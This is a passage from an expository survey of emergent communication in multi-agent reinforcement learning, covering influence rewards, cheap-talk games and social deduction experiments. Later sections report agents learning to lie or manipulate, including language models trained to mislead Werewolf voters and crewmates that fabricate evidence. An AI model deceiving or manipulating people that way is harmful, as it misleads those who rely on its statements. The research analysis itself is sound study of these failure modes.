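Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, built a simpler game in which they could adjust how much the agents' interests conflict. The sender sees its target on a circle and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. The receiver's own target lies b degrees from the sender's, and each agent loses the angle between the chosen point and its own target. If the symbols carry no information, each agent loses 90 degrees on average, for a total of 180. If the receiver picks any point on the shorter arc between the targets, the total is only b. Communication can therefore reduce their combined loss by up to 180 − b degrees, but the agents have to settle how to share that reduction. At b = 180 the total is always 180, so any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the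 other.

Each agent learned only from its own loss, with no reward for communicating. The agents communicated when the conflict was mild, and the lowest total loss rose roughly in proportion to the level of conflict, b. At b = 120, information transfer became chaotic and negligible. For each level of conflict, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 training configurations and reported the one with the lowest total loss, averaged over five runs. The result therefore shows that self-interested agents can learn to communicate in a one-shot game, but it is weaker evidence of how often they will.

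The total loss can also fall while one agent ends up worse off. When Noukhovitch and colleagues let the sender transmit a continuous number instead of a symbol, the totals fell further, but at b = 120 and b = 150 the receiver was finding its own target almost exactly. If it did so perfectly at b = 120, the receiver would lose 0 and the sender 120. Their total loss would be 60 lower than if the sender had conveyed nothing, but the sender's own loss would be 30 higher. Following the literature on animal signals, Noukhovitch and colleagues call this "manipulation" and reserve "communication" for cases where both sides benefit.

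They suggest choosing the training configurations with the lowest sum of squared losses, which favours an even split. In the example above, manipulation scores 120² = 14,400 and an even split scores 60² + 60² = 7,200. But silence scores 16,200, so this measure still ranks manipulation above silence, and they accept that it is only a heuristic. It is safer to compare each agent's loss with its loss in silence.

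Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, used Crawford and Sobel's game to compare learning with the theory. Their version had six states, six messages and 11 actions. In each of 1,000 runs per level of bias, two simple learning algorithms played the game up to ten million times. The algorithms communicated whenever the theory allowed an equilibrium other than babbling, and conveyed less information as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. Below 0.1, where full honesty is an equilibrium, they reached it only when the bias was close to zero. Raising the number of messages from six to nine slowed learning without changing the outcome.

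Condorelli and Furlan's runs nearly always converged, unlike those of Calvano and colleagues, where a biased sender's code kept changing. One difference is that exploration faded to zero in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, while the sender in the other study never stopped experimenting. Another is that both of Condorelli and Furlan's players had to learn. These players couldn't remember earlier rounds, so they couldn't punish a lie. Like the circle game, this result counts against the conjecture that self-interested agents need repeated play before they can communicate.

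### Why one negotiator stayed silent

Noukhovitch and colleagues also repeated the negotiation experiment but could not reproduce the original result, even after working with the original team for several weeks. In the original, opening the symbol channel to self-interested agents moved the outcome from one agent dominating to a fairly even, though unstable, split. In the repeat, agent A took nearly everything with or without the symbols.

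To check whether the agents were finding the code too hard to learn, the researchers replaced the symbols with a mask. Each agent chose which parts of its actual proposal to reveal, and could reveal all of it. Agent B revealed much of its proposal, while agent A learned to hide all of its own. Hiding was in A's interest, since A dominated when neither agent could see the other's proposals and earned less when both could. Because the mask made lying impossible, the experiment tested willingness to disclose rather than cheap talk. It is still good evidence that A withheld information because the agents' interests conflicted, not because the code was hard to learn.

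The rules caused the conflict as much as the agents' values did. B had learned to accept whatever it was offered, so A benefited from staying silent. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore removed the accept action and ended the game only when an agent's proposal matched its opponent's last one. Both agents then did equally badly without a channel. They both did better when they could send symbols, although their rewards remained low and fluctuated during training. The agents were still self-interested and played one-shot games.

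This shows that self-interested negotiators can learn to talk when both need to. The earlier finding still stands for the original rules, because the new rule made the game partly a coordination problem, where an agent that conceals its proposal has little chance of a deal.

### Repeating the game

Even if talk can emerge without repetition, repetition might help in games where one-shot talk fails, such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested this with learners that used simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. Pairs played 50 rounds per episode for 2,000 episodes, and each condition had 15 runs. Each agent could see both agents' actions from the previous round and could send its partner one of four free messages.

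In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with free messages mostly defected and did only slightly better than agents without them. In the stag hunt, they had partial success. In the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to back down, one agent came to exploit the other almost completely. This pattern broadly fits the theory that messages can ease a player's fear of being exploited but not the temptation to exploit the other player.

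A different kind of message did produce cooperation. An agent whose situation was improving sent its partner a token that added 1 to the partner's reward. The partner replied with a token worth +1 if it too was doing well, and −1 if not. In the most successful version, both players cooperated in over 87 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. These tokens change payoffs, so they are not cheap talk, and their success is closer to that of a shared reward.

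Kölle and colleagues' results suggest that repetition is not enough to make cheap talk lead to cooperation, but do not show why. Cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so conflicting interests alone do not rule it out. The learners may have been too weak to find it. On a version of Harvest, the same team's circuits did worse than an ordinary neural network and, for much of training, worse than acting at random.

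### The joint exploration problem

Agents that share a reward also fail to use a channel, even though their interests don't conflict. Neither the speaker nor the listener has a reason to start using the symbols before the other does. Researchers call this a joint exploration problem because both agents have to try the right behaviour at the same time.

Take the earlier game with two equally likely states, A and B, where both agents earn 1 if the listener's action matches the state. Let the speaker send the right symbol for the state with probability ½ + s, and let the listener interpret it correctly with probability ½ + l. Together they succeed with probability

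(½ + s)(½ + l) + (½ − s)(½ − l) = ½ + 2sl.

Each agent's learning signal depends on how much the other has already learned. If either l or s is zero, changing the other makes no difference. If both are 0.05, the agents succeed 50.5 per cent of the time, an improvement so small that random variation can easily hide it. With a perfect listener (l = ½), the same speaker would raise success to 55 per cent.

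In this example, a chance regularity at least pushes both agents in a useful direction. The problem is worse if one state is more common, as in Skyrms's example. If A occurs 80 per cent of the time, the symbol for B is worth acting on only if the speaker sends the right symbol more than 80 per cent of the time. Until then the listener does best by ignoring every message, so the speaker has no reason to improve. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that babbling can be stable when there is a single best action without messages. They add that the bonus for randomness that many training methods use to encourage exploration makes this worse by pushing the speaker back towards random symbols.

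Calvano and colleagues' proof that babbling is unstable does not conflict with this, because their receiver already knows the sender's code and so does not have to learn it. They conjecture that talk would be less informative, and perhaps become babbling, if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender.

### Training agents to signal and to listen

Eccles and colleagues tried to get agents to start communicating by adding a term to the training objective of the speaker, the listener or both. The speaker's term encourages positive signalling, meaning that messages are statistically related to what the speaker sees or does. The listener's term encourages positive listening, meaning that messages change what the listener does.

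For signalling, Eccles and colleagues used the mutual information between a message m and the speaker's experience x, which is H(m) − H(m|x). H measures randomness, so mutual information is high when the speaker uses many different symbols overall but a predictable one in each situation. Maximising this directly worked badly. A speaker that always sends symbol 1 in some situation must go through a stage of sending 1 and 2 equally often before it can switch to 2, and the objective penalises that stage. They therefore aimed for a moderate level of randomness in each situation, typically half the maximum.

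The listening term rewards the listener for the difference between its action probabilities and those of a copy that receives blank messages. Both terms make the agents more likely to start using the channel, but neither favours useful messages over useless ones. Once the agents are using the channel, the ordinary reward can improve the code.

The agents shared a reward in both test games, so conflicting interests could not cause failure. In the first game, a speaker and a listener each saw an image of a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the digits. Without communication, the listener could be right only one time in ten. The second game, Treasure Hunt, had four tunnels with treasure at the bottom of one. One agent could easily find the treasure but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search tunnel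 by tunnel. In the table, a successful run is one whose final reward exceeded 0.2 in the digit game, or 13 in Treasure Hunt, the most that any of 50 runs achieved without a channel.

| Training (50 runs each) | Digit game: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening term | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
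| Signalling term | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both terms | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Without an added term, agents in the digit game never learned to communicate, even though their interests were identical and one symbol per digit would have solved the task. Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much reward each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. This potential gain stayed low for both agents without the added terms. With the listening term, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed, while the signalling term reversed this order. This is direct evidence for the joint exploration problem, since helping either agent gave the other something to learn from.

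The resulting codes were often incomplete. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, leaving its partner to search the others. The partner still acted on the reports. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with a constant stream of the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of about 101.

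They also tried an influence reward, which rewards the speaker for messages that change the listener's behaviour. It succeeded in none of 50 runs of the digit game and did not significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt. They point out that in the digit game, a speaker can maximise its influence on a given listener with messages unrelated to the digit it sees. Such messages tell the listener nothing about the digit. The signalling term avoids this problem by tying messages to what the speaker sees.

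In their cooperative negotiation game, Villanger and Bojesen adapted the signalling term to continuous messages by penalising messages that were too similar. Over 30 runs, the average best score rose from 0.951 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.987 with the signalling term alone. So agents that share a reward can miss some of the benefit of communication even in a game where they do fairly well.

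### Finding a channel

All these agents had a channel that worked everywhere. In practice, communication may depend on location. For example, two satellites can exchange laser signals only within line of sight. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a maze in which a sender knows which of two exits is correct and a receiver in another room has to choose one. The sender's messages get through only if both agents are in working phone booths. The agents share a reward of 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

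None of the existing methods that Lo and colleagues tried did better than guessing. These included an influence reward and two methods that gave agents access to the full game state during training. Messages have no effect in most of the maze, so the agents can't start learning to communicate until both happen to enter the booths and one sends a message that the other uses.

Their solution splits the task into two stages. In the first, the sender earns extra reward for being where its actions can change what the receiver observes, which leads it to the booth. The training method also prevents the agents from giving messages any meaning during this stage, so that they don't settle on a poor code too early. In the second, the training signal passes from the receiver's network back into the sender's, and the agents learn a code this way.

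Averaged over four runs, this method earned clearly more than guessing, and removing either the search for booths or the shared training signal brought the agents back to 0.25. The extra reward also led the sender to choose a reliable booth over a nearer one that lost half of all messages. With a fixed bonus for reaching any working booth instead, the sender went to the nearer one.

The method makes learning easier partly by relaxing the conditions. It needs a simulator to calculate how the sender's actions affect the receiver, and a shared training signal, which competitors would have little reason to accept.

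### The same remedies when interests conflict

Neither Eccles and colleagues nor Lo and colleagues tested their remedies on agents with conflicting interests. Eccles and colleagues warn that both signalling and listening could make such agents easier to exploit, although they note that their terms mainly serve to get the channel into use. In the negotiation game, for example, a term that made the silent agent, A, reveal its proposals would have increased the flow of information and the joint reward, but at A's expense. If training continued to reward A for signalling, the result could be manipulation in Noukhovitch and colleagues' sense. If the term faded after helping the agents start talking, A could learn to go quiet again, and its silence would be better evidence of conflict than the silence of agents that never learned to use the channel.

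## How agents are rewarded for influence, by message or by predicted response

Eccles and colleagues designed signalling and listening terms that reward agents for using a channel, whether or not the messages achieve anything. An agent receives an influence reward for changing what another agent does. This reward failed in Eccles and colleagues' cooperative digit game, but Jaques and colleagues had developed it for Cleanup and Harvest, where agents' interests conflict. They used the same formula to reward influential messages and influential actions, so their results allow a comparison between sending messages and predicting other agents' responses.

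### The formula

An agent with an influence reward learns from a weighted sum:

total reward = α × environment reward + β × influence.

The experimenter sets the weights α and β. Influence is how much the agent's choice c, which may be an action or a symbol, changes what another agent does. The training program measures it by comparing two sets of probabilities for the other agent's action a. The first, p(a | c), is for the choice the agent actually made. The second, p(a), is the average over all the choices the agent could have made, weighted by how often it makes each one. To find this average, the program replaces the actual choice with each counterfactual one in turn and records how the other agent would respond.

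The influence of c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets:

influence of c = Σₐ p(a | c) ln [p(a | c) / p(a)].

This is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that affects several others earns the sum of its influence on each.

The program changes only the agent's choice and keeps everything else fixed, including what the other agent sees and remembers. Otherwise, it could count correlation as influence. For example, two agents that both see an apple may both walk towards it, although neither has affected the other.

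Suppose a speaker has two symbols, and a listener goes to the river with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. If the speaker sends both equally often, the listener goes with an average probability of 0.5. The first symbol then earns 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, and by symmetry so does the second. The rewards change if the speaker uses the symbols unequally, even though the listener responds to each in the same way as before:

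| How often the speaker sends the first symbol | Listener's average probability of going | First symbol earns | Second symbol earns | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| A tenth of the time | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Always | 0.9 | 0 | not sent | 0 |

If the listener ignored the symbols, the speaker would earn nothing however it used them.

In the middle row, the speaker's reward for the rare symbol is about fifty times its reward for the common one, because the rare symbol moves the listener further from its usual behaviour. The speaker therefore gains by sending the rare symbol more often, even if it has nothing more to report. As the rare symbol becomes more common, the listener's average behaviour shifts and the reward for that symbol falls, until both symbols bring the same reward. The formula therefore pushes the speaker towards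 using its symbols equally often, whatever is happening in the world.

### Influence as mutual information

On average, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the agent's choice and the other agent's action. The definition of mutual information is

I = Σ p(c, a) ln [p(c, a) / (p(c) p(a))],

where the sum covers every combination of c and a. The probability of a combination, p(c, a), equals p(c) × p(a | c). Substituting this in both places cancels p(c) inside the logarithm and leaves

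I = Σ p(c) × {Σₐ p(a | c) ln [p(a | c) / p(a)]}.

The part in braces is the influence reward for choice c. The outer sum averages this reward over the agent's choices, weighting each by how often the agent makes it.

The average reward in the first row also equals how much knowing the symbol reduces the entropy of the listener's action. With equally frequent symbols, the entropy is 0.693 nats when the symbol is unknown and 0.325 nats when it is known, a difference of 0.368 nats.

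Eccles and colleagues' signalling term measures the mutual information between the message and the speaker's experience. The influence reward depends only on the listener's response, so it can reward symbols unrelated to anything the speaker sees.

The probabilities in the formula are conditional on what the listener sees. If the program instead averaged over the symbols the speaker might send given everything the speaker sees, a speaker with a perfectly consistent code would get no reward for influence, because it would send only one symbol in each situation.

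Jaques and colleagues reward each choice separately so that an agent can more easily learn which of its choices had an effect. They caution that whether agents learn to maximise mutual information depends on how training unfolds. They also tried other measures of the difference between the two sets of probabilities and found that the choice of measure mattered little.

They expected agents with high mutual information between their actions to coordinate better. But Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, argue that agents can coordinate closely on an option with a lower reward. In their example, two agents share a reward of 11 if both rescue animal A and 7 if both rescue animal B, and lose 30 if they go to different animals. If they always rescue A, they get 11, but their actions have no mutual information because neither agent's action ever varies. If one agent instead chooses between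 A and B by tossing a coin and the other follows, they average only 9, but their mutual information is 0.69 nats. With α at 1, the influence formula gives the coin toss a higher total than always rescuing A once β exceeds about 2.9.

In this game, Li and colleagues tested two related methods that maximise mutual information. Both were more likely to settle on an inferior rescue than Li and colleagues' own method, which strengthens the link between agents' behaviour only in episodes that went well. They did not test Jaques and colleagues' influence reward in the game, but they expect it to have the same weakness.

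### Influence by visible action

In the first version of the influence reward, agents influence others through their actions. At each step, the influencers act first, and the other agents see those actions before choosing their own. The program varies an influencer's action and reads another agent's response from that agent's network. This requires access to the other agent's policy during training, a setup called centralised training. Influence runs only from the influencers to the other agents, because an agent that acts first cannot respond to one that acts later in the same step. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest, out of five agents.

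The influencer receives the bonus for its actions, on top of its reward for collecting apples. In the best Cleanup setting, the agents it influenced also earned a bonus for being influenced, which gave them a reason to respond even when doing so brought them no apples.

The influence reward led agents in Cleanup to communicate even though they had no message channel. One influencer learned to move only when pursuing an apple and to stand still otherwise. If it moved towards an apple that another agent couldn't see, that agent could infer that an apple was there, and if it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this code to the waggle dance of bees.

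In a simpler test, one agent was trapped in a box and another could either release it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary self-interested agents never opened the box once training had settled. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, because freeing the other agent greatly changed what it did next. The reward depends on how much another agent's behaviour changes, regardless of whether the change helps that agent, so an agent able to trap others could earn the reward that way too.

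*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by how each affects the target's decision. In coercion, the target changes its behaviour to avoid a penalty. In Cleanup and Harvest, for example, an agent could drive a neighbour away by threatening to fine it with the fining beam. The agent would earn the influence reward for this just as it would for a helpful signal about apples. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence others in non-cooperative ways, and that the results may depend on the task and on the balance between α and β.

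### Influence by message

The second version adds a channel for symbols. Each agent's network passes an image of its surroundings through a convolutional layer, which picks out local patterns, and then through two ordinary layers of 32 units each. Next, an LSTM layer carries information from one step to the next. The network then splits into two heads, one that chooses actions and one that chooses symbols. At the next step, each agent's LSTM receives the symbols that all the agents sent.

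To calculate influence, the program replaces the symbol an agent sent at the previous step with each alternative and uses the listener's network to compute how the listener's action probabilities change. This again requires access to the listener's policy during training. The one-step delay removes the need for a fixed order, so every agent can influence every other.

In this version, only the message head receives the influence bonus. The acting head learns from the agent's own environment reward alone, so an agent earns no bonus for influencing others through its movements. The bonus can still affect how the agent acts, because the two heads share the layers below them and training the message head can change the information available to the acting head.

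In the best setting for Cleanup, α was 0 for the message head, so it received no environment reward. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that influence alone can be enough to train effective communication. But this setting also gave the speaker no reason to prefer one listener action over another, as long as its symbol made a difference. The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, distorts its message to get the action it prefers. The Cleanup result therefore shows that self-interested agents can learn to act on messages, but not that speakers will send useful ones for selfish reasons.

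In Harvest, the best setting kept the weight on environmental reward (α) at 1 and set the weight on influence (β) to about 4.8. A message with 0.37 nats of influence over one listener therefore gave the message head the same reward as about 1.8 apples. The speakers had a stake in the outcome, but they also had a strong additional incentive to send influential messages.

### Influence by action, with predicted effects

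In the third version, each agent uses its own model of other agents (MOA) instead of access to their networks. The MOA is a second set of ordinary and LSTM layers attached to the agent's convolutional layer. It takes the agent's own view and everyone's latest actions, and predicts each other agent's next action. It learns by comparing these predictions with what the others do, so it doesn't need to know their rewards or policies.

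For each action it could have taken, the agent then uses its model of other agents (MOA) to predict how another agent would respond, and calculates its influence from these predictions. The bonus for influence goes to the policy that chooses actions, as in the first version. Because the MOA predicts other agents' actions at the next timestep, all the agents can influence each other.

| | Visible action | Message | Action with an MOA |
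|---|---|---|---|
| What the program varies | The influencer's action | The symbol sent one step earlier | The agent's action |
| Source of the other agent's response | That agent's own policy | That agent's own policy | The agent's prediction |
| Policy that earns the bonus | Acting | Messages only | Acting |
| Who can influence whom | Influencers affect the others | Everyone affects everyone | Everyone affects everyone in view |

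Both the message version and the MOA version compute how another agent would have responded to a different choice, so "talking versus counterfactual modelling" is a misleading description of the comparison. The message version uses the listener's actual policy for this, which is a better source than the learned approximation the MOA version uses.

The MOA agents can also communicate to some extent. Each receives the latest actions of all the others as input, so an agent can signal by moving, as the influencer in Cleanup did. The two versions differ in how agents exert influence, which policy earns the bonus, and how accurately the program can determine the response. Any of these could account for a difference in their scores.

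Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had a model of other agents (MOA) but earned no influence reward. The prediction task could help these agents act only by improving the layers it shared with the policy. They did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents that also earned the influence reward, so better shared layers did not explain the full benefit of having an MOA.

### Why prediction errors matter

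An agent with a model of other agents (MOA) calculates its own influence bonus, so prediction errors distort its reward. Suppose a neighbour ignores the agent and turns left half the time. The agent alternates between two actions, and its MOA wrongly predicts that the neighbour will turn left with probability 0.7 after one and 0.3 after the other. The agent then receives a bonus of about 0.08 nats per step for influence it doesn't have. When the bonus is weighted by about 2.5, the best value for Harvest, it adds as much reward per step as a fifth of an apple.

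These errors don't average out, because the divergence is never negative. If an agent has no real influence, any predicted difference between the effects of its actions adds to its reward. Early in training, the MOA may also fail to predict the effects an agent does have, and the agent then gets no reward for them. The reward for the same behaviour can therefore change as the MOA improves, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what works.

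The other agent's next action is hard to predict accurately because it depends on how the world changes and on what that agent sees and remembers. If the agent is out of view, the MOA has little information for predicting its action. Jaques and colleagues therefore give the bonus only for influence over agents within the influencer's field of view. In the best settings for both games, they also trained the MOA only on visible agents.

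This rule could encourage agents to stay close together. Jaques and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people also seek each other's company. But they describe earlier work by Guckelsberger and colleagues in which video game characters designed to influence a player's future state tended simply to stay near the player. In Cleanup, the river and the orchard are some distance apart, so an agent cleaning the river may earn no bonus for influencing agents waiting for apples.

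The calculation also measures influence only one step ahead. If an agent cleans the river and the others rush to pick the apples that later grow as a result, the cleaner receives no influence reward for this. The reward may still help agents coordinate, but it doesn't directly reflect the main way cleaning affects the rest of the group.

### Whether influential messages must be useful

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem of non-cooperative influence. A message can only give another agent information, whereas an action can change that agent's behaviour by changing its circumstances, for instance by fining it. The listener is free to ignore messages, and its acting policy learns only from environment reward. They therefore expect the listener to change its action only if a message helps it earn more, so a message would have to be useful to the listener to influence it.

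Part of this argument is sound. A listener that understands the speaker's code and chooses the best action for itself can't do worse on average than it would by ignoring the messages, because it can always ignore them. This assumes that the other agents don't respond to the listener being better informed by changing their behaviour.

Jaques and colleagues compared 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points for both games. Agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. However, the messages may not have caused the higher rewards, because agents in runs that went well for other reasons might have both earned more and responded more to messages.

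Even if messages can't hurt such a listener, they may help it very little. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard example in which a professor writes recommendation letters to an employer. One third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever a student is hired. Without informative letters, the employer hires nobody and both get 0.

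Suppose the professor always describes strong students as strong, but also describes some of the weak ones that way. The employer does best to trust the letters as long as the professor lies about fewer than half of the weak students. The first four columns below follow from Lin and colleagues' analysis, and the last applies the influence formula to their example:

| Share of weak students called strong | Share of students hired | Professor's average payoff | Employer's average payoff | Average influence (nats) |
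|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| A quarter | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Just under half | Just under 2/3 | Just under 0.67 | Just above 0 | 0.64 |
| All | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The professor earns the same influence reward for honest letters as for letters that are almost as dishonest as the employer will tolerate, although the employer gains 0.33 from the first and almost nothing from the second. The reward is highest when the professor lies about a quarter of the weak students, because half of the letters are then favourable and half are not. This would be true even if the professor learned from influence alone, like the message head in Cleanup, and didn't care how many students got jobs. Setting α to zero therefore removes the selfish reason to lie, but the influence reward can still encourage lying.

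A speaker can earn an influence reward for a message that doesn't help the listener. For example, if two patches of apples are equally good, the listener loses nothing by choosing between them according to the message, and the speaker is rewarded for influencing that choice.

Messages can also help the listener while harming the group. In Harvest, an agent that learns from a message where the last apples in a patch are can earn more by eating them, after which none grow back. The argument from the listener's freedom to ignore messages concerns only the listener's own reward, so it cannot establish that influential messages improve collective reward.

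### Listeners that have not learned to ignore lies

A listener can ignore bad messages only once it has learned which ones are bad. At the start of training, it may react to symbols arbitrarily, and a speaker can exploit this to gain influence without conveying information.

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes cooperative teams that included one self-interested agent, which sent false messages while the cooperative agents told the truth. When the cooperative agents continued training alongside it, they learned to counteract the false messages and their performance no longer suffered. The self-interested agent then did significantly worse. This supports the idea that listeners can learn to protect themselves, though they needed further training.

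Listeners that don't keep learning lack this protection. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to influence votes in One Night Werewolf, where players try to identify a hidden Werewolf. The trained model played the Minion, who knows the Werewolf's identity and wins if the Werewolf escapes. It earned reward for persuading the others to vote for an innocent player of its choice. The other players were pretrained models that did not learn from the games.

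For all five models that Zhang and colleagues trained, other players voted for the chosen target more often. The increase ranged from 2 to 29 per cent, and the Werewolf team's win rate rose by 4 to 48 per cent. Unlike the reward Jaques and colleagues used, this one specifies which way the votes should move. But the listeners were just as free to ignore what they heard, and following the Minion's advice made the innocent players more likely to lose.

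### The reply from repeated play

Jaques and colleagues answer the worry about lying with the argument from repeated play. If a speaker lied, its listener would gradually stop responding to its messages, and the speaker would lose the influence reward.

This is a reasonable answer to lies that leave the listener worse off than silence would, if the listener can catch them. But Lin and colleagues point out that when a speaker deals with a series of different listeners, its reputation can keep it honest only if the listeners can pass on what they have learned. Otherwise it can claim to be reliable and exploit each new listener in turn.

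In the recommendation example, repetition protects the employer less when the professor is partly honest. The employer still gains slightly from letters that misdescribe just under half of the weak students. If it compares trusting these letters with ignoring them, it will keep trusting them, however many it receives. The professor therefore keeps its influence, and the employer never gets most of the benefit of honest letters.

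The employer could do better by refusing to hire anyone until the letters improve. Lin and colleagues point out that a far-sighted employer might do this, giving up some good hires now to make the professor more honest later. The agents trained by Jaques and colleagues value future rewards, but each adjusts its behaviour to what the others are currently doing, so they have little reason to learn such a boycott, which helps only if the speaker changes in response.

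Lin and colleagues' own method penalises the sender during training whenever the receiver would do better by responding to a message differently. In their experiments, receivers ended up ignoring senders trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Senders trained with the penalty learned the scheme that was best for themselves, which was to describe strong students truthfully and lie about just under half of the weak ones. Another method, which passed the receiver's training signal back to the sender, produced honest letters.

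The constraint ensures that listening is worthwhile, but not that the receiver benefits much. To make the sender more honest, Lin and colleagues required its messages to benefit the receiver by some minimum amount. The sender became more honest as they raised this minimum and penalised violations more heavily. In effect, the requirement pushes the sender to be useful to the receiver, which the receiver's freedom to ignore messages does not do.

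### Rewarding influence in a particular direction

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) addresses the problem differently, by measuring an agent's effect on another agent's expected return instead of on its choice of action. Like the original formula, the measure compares what the agent did with an average over its alternatives, but the result can be negative, so it distinguishes help from harm. In the recommendation example, honest letters would raise the employer's payoff by 0.33 compared with sending no letters, while lying about just under half of the weak students would raise it by almost nothing. Jaques and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which agents simulate how their actions affect others' future rewards as a form of "empathy". The drawback is that an agent must estimate what the others gain, whereas the original influence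 reward requires only their actions.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward messages that move listeners towards the truth. They trained small language models to play a version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter. Before the discussion and after each message, the program prompts each living crewmate for its vote and adds up the probabilities they give to the real imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in this total. For example, if three crewmates each move from 0.25 to 0.5, the speaker earns 0.75. Calculating this reward requires the imposter's identity during training.

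Sarkar and colleagues separately trained the crewmates to identify the imposter from what they saw and heard. This listening task greatly improved the crewmates' win rate over reinforcement learning alone, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The listening task also directly rewarded crewmates for learning which messages were informative, whereas the listeners in Cleanup and Harvest were rewarded for this only through the apples they collected.

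The speakers became more likely to name the imposter, but they would often "simply make up evidence" that would persuade the others to vote for the right player. The reward depended on what the listeners believed about the imposter, so made-up evidence could earn as much reward as an accurate report if it was equally convincing. Sarkar and colleagues trained the imposters with the reward reversed, which rewarded them for moving the crewmates away from the truth. The imposters learned to talk like crewmates and accuse someone else, and the crewmates sometimes believed them.

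## Messages against models of other agents in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the three versions of the influence reward in three separate experiments, each covering both Cleanup and Harvest. The purpose was to find out whether each kind of agent did better with the influence reward than without it, not to compare messages with modelling. Agents that earned the reward through messages scored 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, while agents that earned it with a model of other agents (MOA) scored 392 and 588.

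### The three experiments

Groups of five agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. For each kind of agent, Jaques and colleagues tried many random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. They reported results for the best combination, averaged over five random seeds. A seed determines the random events in a run, so results from several seeds show how much depends on luck.

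Each experiment compared the influence agents with plain A3C learners and with an ablated version, which kept the extra parts of the influence agents but dropped the influence reward:

- In the visible-action experiment, the ablated agents could see what the others had just done, even outside their field of view.
- In the message experiment, the ablated agents had the same channel but learned to choose symbols from environment reward alone.
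- In the MOA experiment, the ablated agents learned to predict the others' actions but earned nothing for influencing them.

These comparisons test whether extra information or a larger network could fully explain the improvement. Seeing other agents' actions helped somewhat even without the influence reward. Agents with a communication channel earned significantly higher collective reward with the influence reward than without it for most of training in both games. The channel alone therefore does not explain the message agents' success, which fits the earlier evidence that self-interested agents often leave a channel unused.

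The ablated MOA agents did better than plain learners but worse than the influence agents, so better shared layers did not seem to explain the full benefit of the MOA. But in the best settings, the prediction task had a weight of 15.0 in Cleanup and 10.9 in Harvest for the influence agents, and only 1.3 and 1.7 for the ablated ones. Some of the influence agents' advantage could therefore come from better-trained shared layers, though probably not much, since the search over settings could have picked a higher weight for the ablated agents if that had helped them.

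### Final scores

The table shows the collective reward at the end of training. The last two columns show each score divided by the plain learner's score in the same game.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest | Cleanup, relative to plain | Harvest, relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 89 | 485 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Influence by visible action | 190 | 1073 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
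| Influence by message | 166 | 951 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Influence by action with an MOA | 392 | 588 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The inequity aversion scores come from Hughes and colleagues, whose agents were penalized for earning more or less than the others and had to see everyone's rewards. The influence agents did not need to see them. Jaques and colleagues present their results as an improvement on the inequity aversion scores, but the MOA agents beat those scores only in Cleanup, and the other two versions only in Harvest.

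The message agents scored lower than the MOA agents in Cleanup but higher in Harvest. They roughly doubled the plain learners' score in both games, as did the visible-action agents, which had no message channel. The MOA agents scored more than four times as high as plain learners in Cleanup, but only about a fifth higher in Harvest. The difference between talk and action therefore does not fully explain the reversal. An explanation also has to account for why the MOA version helped so much more in Cleanup than in Harvest.

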